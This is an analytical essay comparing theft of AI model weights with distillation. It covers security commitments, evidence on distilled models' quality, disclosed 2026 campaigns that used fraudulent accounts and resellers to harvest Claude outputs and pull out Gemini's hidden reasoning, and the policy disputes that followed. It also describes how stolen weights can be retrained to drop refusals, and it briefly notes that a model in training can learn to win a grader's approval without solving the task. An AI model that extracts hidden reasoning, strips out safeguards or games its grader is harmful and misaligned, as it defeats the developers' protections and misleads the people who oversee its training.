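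In the scenario, China remains around six months behind the United States until it steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027. In response, the US government helps tighten security. Dean expected American companies to reach level 3 for weights during 2026, which is consistent with the outside estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The theft is a plot assumption, although Dean reports that a poll at security workshops found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

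Dean's scenario also suggests why a stolen model might stay useful for longer than the objection assumes. If AI can speed up AI research, the thief can use the stolen model to help build the next one, so the weights would provide some of the generative advantage that RAND's researchers attribute to insights. This has begun to look realistic. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents now complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They still fail at about three quarters of the harder tasks in writing inference code. A thief would also have to pay for that work, so a state with plenty of chips would benefit far more than a criminal group.

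### What developers have committed to protect

The security commitments that leading developers published in 2025 were mainly about weight theft. In May, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The security standard was meant to make the weights harder to steal, through measures such as two-person authorization and limits on outgoing data. A separate deployment standard covered misuse of the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and neither standard included a commitment to prevent distillation.

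The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* took its security levels directly from RAND and recommended about SL2 to SL4, depending on which dangerous capabilities a model had. These levels also concerned the theft of weights, and one reason it gave was that people with the weights could remove the safeguards. Companies often revise such policies, so these two documents show only the position in 2025.

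Developers address distillation mostly through their terms of service, which commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. These terms protect the developer's business whether or not the model is dangerous. The 2025 safety commitments, by contrast, called for stricter protection of the weights as a model's capabilities became more dangerous. They had no matching scale for distillation, although a distilled model with the same dangerous capability could do the same harm. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by treating a model's outputs as critical assets too.

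## How close distillation comes to a stolen model

A distilled model, like a stolen one, runs outside the original developer's control, and its owner can fine-tune it freely. It is unclear how much of the original's capability the distilled model has.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that it was broadly reasonable to worry less about distillation because the copy is usually of lower quality, but warned against overconfidence. Distillation sometimes makes a model more robust. It also saves the attacker computing power and lets them do without the original's training data and some of the know-how behind it. An attacker who wants the model for one narrow job may need only a small part of its abilities, and researchers had already had some success with this "task-specific distillation".

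### What distilled models can do

The best-known evidence that distillation falls short of stealing a model is now old. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the training did not improve the models' scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and sometimes lowered them. The raters had mostly rewarded style. In one example, the best imitation model answered a technical question with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

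Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues generated 6,000 questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, and a model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. They thought matching ChatGPT broadly would take either far more data or a stronger starting model, and distillers have since obtained both.

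The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a more recent comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek used it to produce 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned several smaller open models on them. It also trained the 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, to test whether it could do as well without learning from R1. The scores are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

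| Test | R1, the teacher | 32B model distilled from R1 | 32B model, reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |

Distillation closed 78 percent of the gap between reinforcement learning alone and R1 in mathematics, 66 percent in programming and 43 percent in science. Science may have gained least because it depends more on knowledge, and a smaller model can store less of it. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9 percent of the competition problems, against 16.0 percent for Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but got only about half Claude's score on the science test.

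DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had R1's complete reasoning and nobody tried to stop it. An outsider usually has less to work with. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, companies typically hide most of a model's reasoning from users. They can also train their own smaller models on the teacher's internal probabilities, which outsiders rarely see. But DeepSeek didn't try to make the best possible copy. It skipped a final round of reinforcement learning that it expected to help substantially, and its student models were far smaller than R1, which has 671 billion weights.

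Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. The research group guesses that distillation can bring a developer close to a frontier model's broad capabilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The savings can be much larger for narrow skills. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. Another example is OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI treats as a distilled version of GPT-5. Human voters preferred the full model only 56 percent of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

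Other research also finds savings from distillation but leaves the limit on quality unclear. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), which measures computing power alongside test scores, finds distillation highly efficient. *Distillation Scaling Laws* cites several families of models, including Google's Gemma, that became more capable when their developers used distillation in the main training run, but it also cites one study that found the opposite. Nevo was therefore right to be cautious. A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher, but how much weaker depends on the skill, the size of the new model and the training that follows.

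### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

Outsiders have also distilled commercial models on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the developers mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, programming and use of software tools. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

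The developers reached Claude through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced the accounts Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

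Google disclosed a smaller case that month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google recognized the attack in real time and says it protected the reasoning. It did not name a company. Google calls such attacks "model extraction", but this was distillation. Google attributed the attempts it saw in 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, and observed no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

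The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. CNAS concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but it would be about 8 to 21 times as large. The three companies' shares were also far from equal. If the exchanges were all about the same length, DeepSeek collected only 1 to 4 billion tokens.

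That may still be enough to be useful, because Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. At $40 per million, Anthropic's current output price for Claude Fable 5.2, those tokens would cost $160,000, well within the $1 million budget RAND allows an OC3 operation. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, which would cost $4 million at the same price. These sums exclude the chips and staff needed to train the new model, but they are small compared with the estimated $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

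### Using a model as a teacher, cleaner and judge

CNAS describes four ways to use a stronger model's answers in training a new one:

- **Synthetic data.** The stronger model writes new problems, scenarios and solutions, and the new model trains on them.
- **Reasoning traces.** The distiller collects the steps by which the stronger model reaches its answers, so that the new model learns the method as well as the result.
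- **Data cleaning.** The stronger model removes errors, duplicates and poor material from training data that the distiller already has.
- **Grading.** The new model attempts a problem, the stronger model judges the attempt, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge approved.

Data cleaning and grading go beyond imitation, because the new model doesn't learn to reproduce the stronger model's text. With grading, it learns from its own attempts and could in principle find solutions that the stronger model would not have found. CNAS gives the example of translating a whole codebase into another programming language. Only a very capable model can tell whether every connected feature still works, so access to one for grading could be valuable even to a developer with plenty of data.

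Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader in this way. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that it made much difference, because the number of samples was very small, graders are unreliable in reinforcement learning, and the strongest models cost too much to use this way. DeepSeek itself avoided using models as graders for R1's reasoning tasks because the model in training may learn to get high scores from the grader without solving the problem.

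Lambert thinks distillation helps most early in the final stages of training, especially when a developer enters a field where it has little experience. A long process of filtering and reinforcement learning then follows. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and developers of fully open models have had trouble replacing older teachers with newer ones. Epoch AI likewise expects companies that distill to need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, which a thief who took the model's weights could skip.

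### Safeguards in the copy

A distilled model may never have had the original's safeguards, so a thief's ability to remove them is a weaker reason to treat theft as the greater danger. A distiller who asks only programming questions gets thousands of good programs and hardly any refusals, so the new model has little chance to learn when to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such a model could be strong at coding but have learned "little, if any" of the original's safety training, and Anthropic gives a similar warning.

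The distiller can add safeguards of its own. DeepSeek trained R1 with the help of 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe, and tested a separate filter for risky requests. But anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this makes open models easier to misuse.

The original model's safeguards still restrict what a distiller can collect. If an API refuses detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, or passes them to a weaker model, the distiller gets no expert answers to train on. A thief who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing those questions. The protection is only partial, because the copy can gain general skill in science or programming from answers to harmless questions, and the distiller can add specialized knowledge from elsewhere. Epoch AI points out that companies could also reserve their most powerful models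 for themselves or for selected customers. A distiller without access couldn't query those models, but an intruder on the developer's network might still be able to steal them.

### The dispute over distillation

Like RAND, CNAS warns that distillation gets around the protection of weights. A distiller can also repeat the process with each new model, as MiniMax did, whereas stolen weights don't improve on their own. Once one Chinese company has distilled a model, other Chinese developers can distill that company's model. And because American servers generate the data, the Chinese companies can save their own scarce chips for other uses.

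CNAS argues that if distillation weren't worthwhile, capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" by using it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. If 100 billion tokens cost only a few million dollars, even a modest improvement could justify the expense.

Sokhansanj, a critic of the American position, denied in July 2026 that distillation is theft and questioned how much it contributes. The objection to the word "theft" has some force, since the developer keeps its weights and the distiller never copies them. But the access can still be illegal. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorized access under American law.

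The US government uses the language of theft but doesn't claim that a distilled model equals a stolen one. On April 23, 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He wrote that the distilled models don't have the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The security association ASIS reports that he objected because distillers can sell products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, and can deliberately strip out security protocols. The day before the memo, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would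 create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them.

In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. China's commerce ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies used false accounts to get access that the developers had denied them.

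An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### What a stolen model would skip

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how far ahead a theft would put an attacker. Researchers can measure this lag by comparing when a closed model and an open one first reach the same score on a test. *How far behind are open models* makes this comparison at score intervals of about five percentage points.

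Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

Anyone can download Kimi, so an attacker doesn't have to distill or steal anything to get a model that capable. Stealing the best closed model would put the attacker three months further ahead, or six to seven months ahead in hacking ability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' figures imply that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, it about doubles in three months and grows four- to fivefold in six to seven. The gain would be larger if the attacker stole a model that the developer hadn't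 released. Test scores may also understate the lag, because distilled models can do better on popular tests than in general use.

We can't tell from the lag how much distillation contributes, because Moonshot also has its own researchers, chips and training methods, and it can learn from published research. Without distillation, its models might be four months behind, or a year. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. That doesn't mean distillation explains Kimi's three-month lead over Ergo, since the two companies differ in many other ways.

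CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. This pattern doesn't settle the matter either, because science and programming may be easier to distill, or Chinese companies may have spent more of their limited resources on commercially useful skills.

Release dates can rule out some models as teachers. The blogger scaling01 writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no influence on Kimi K3 as a teacher, though older Claude models may have had some.

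A direct test would train the same frontier model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outside researchers have neither the Chinese companies' models nor their data. DeepSeek's comparison of two 32-billion-weight models comes closest, but it was done on a much smaller scale and with a teacher model whose reasoning was not hidden.
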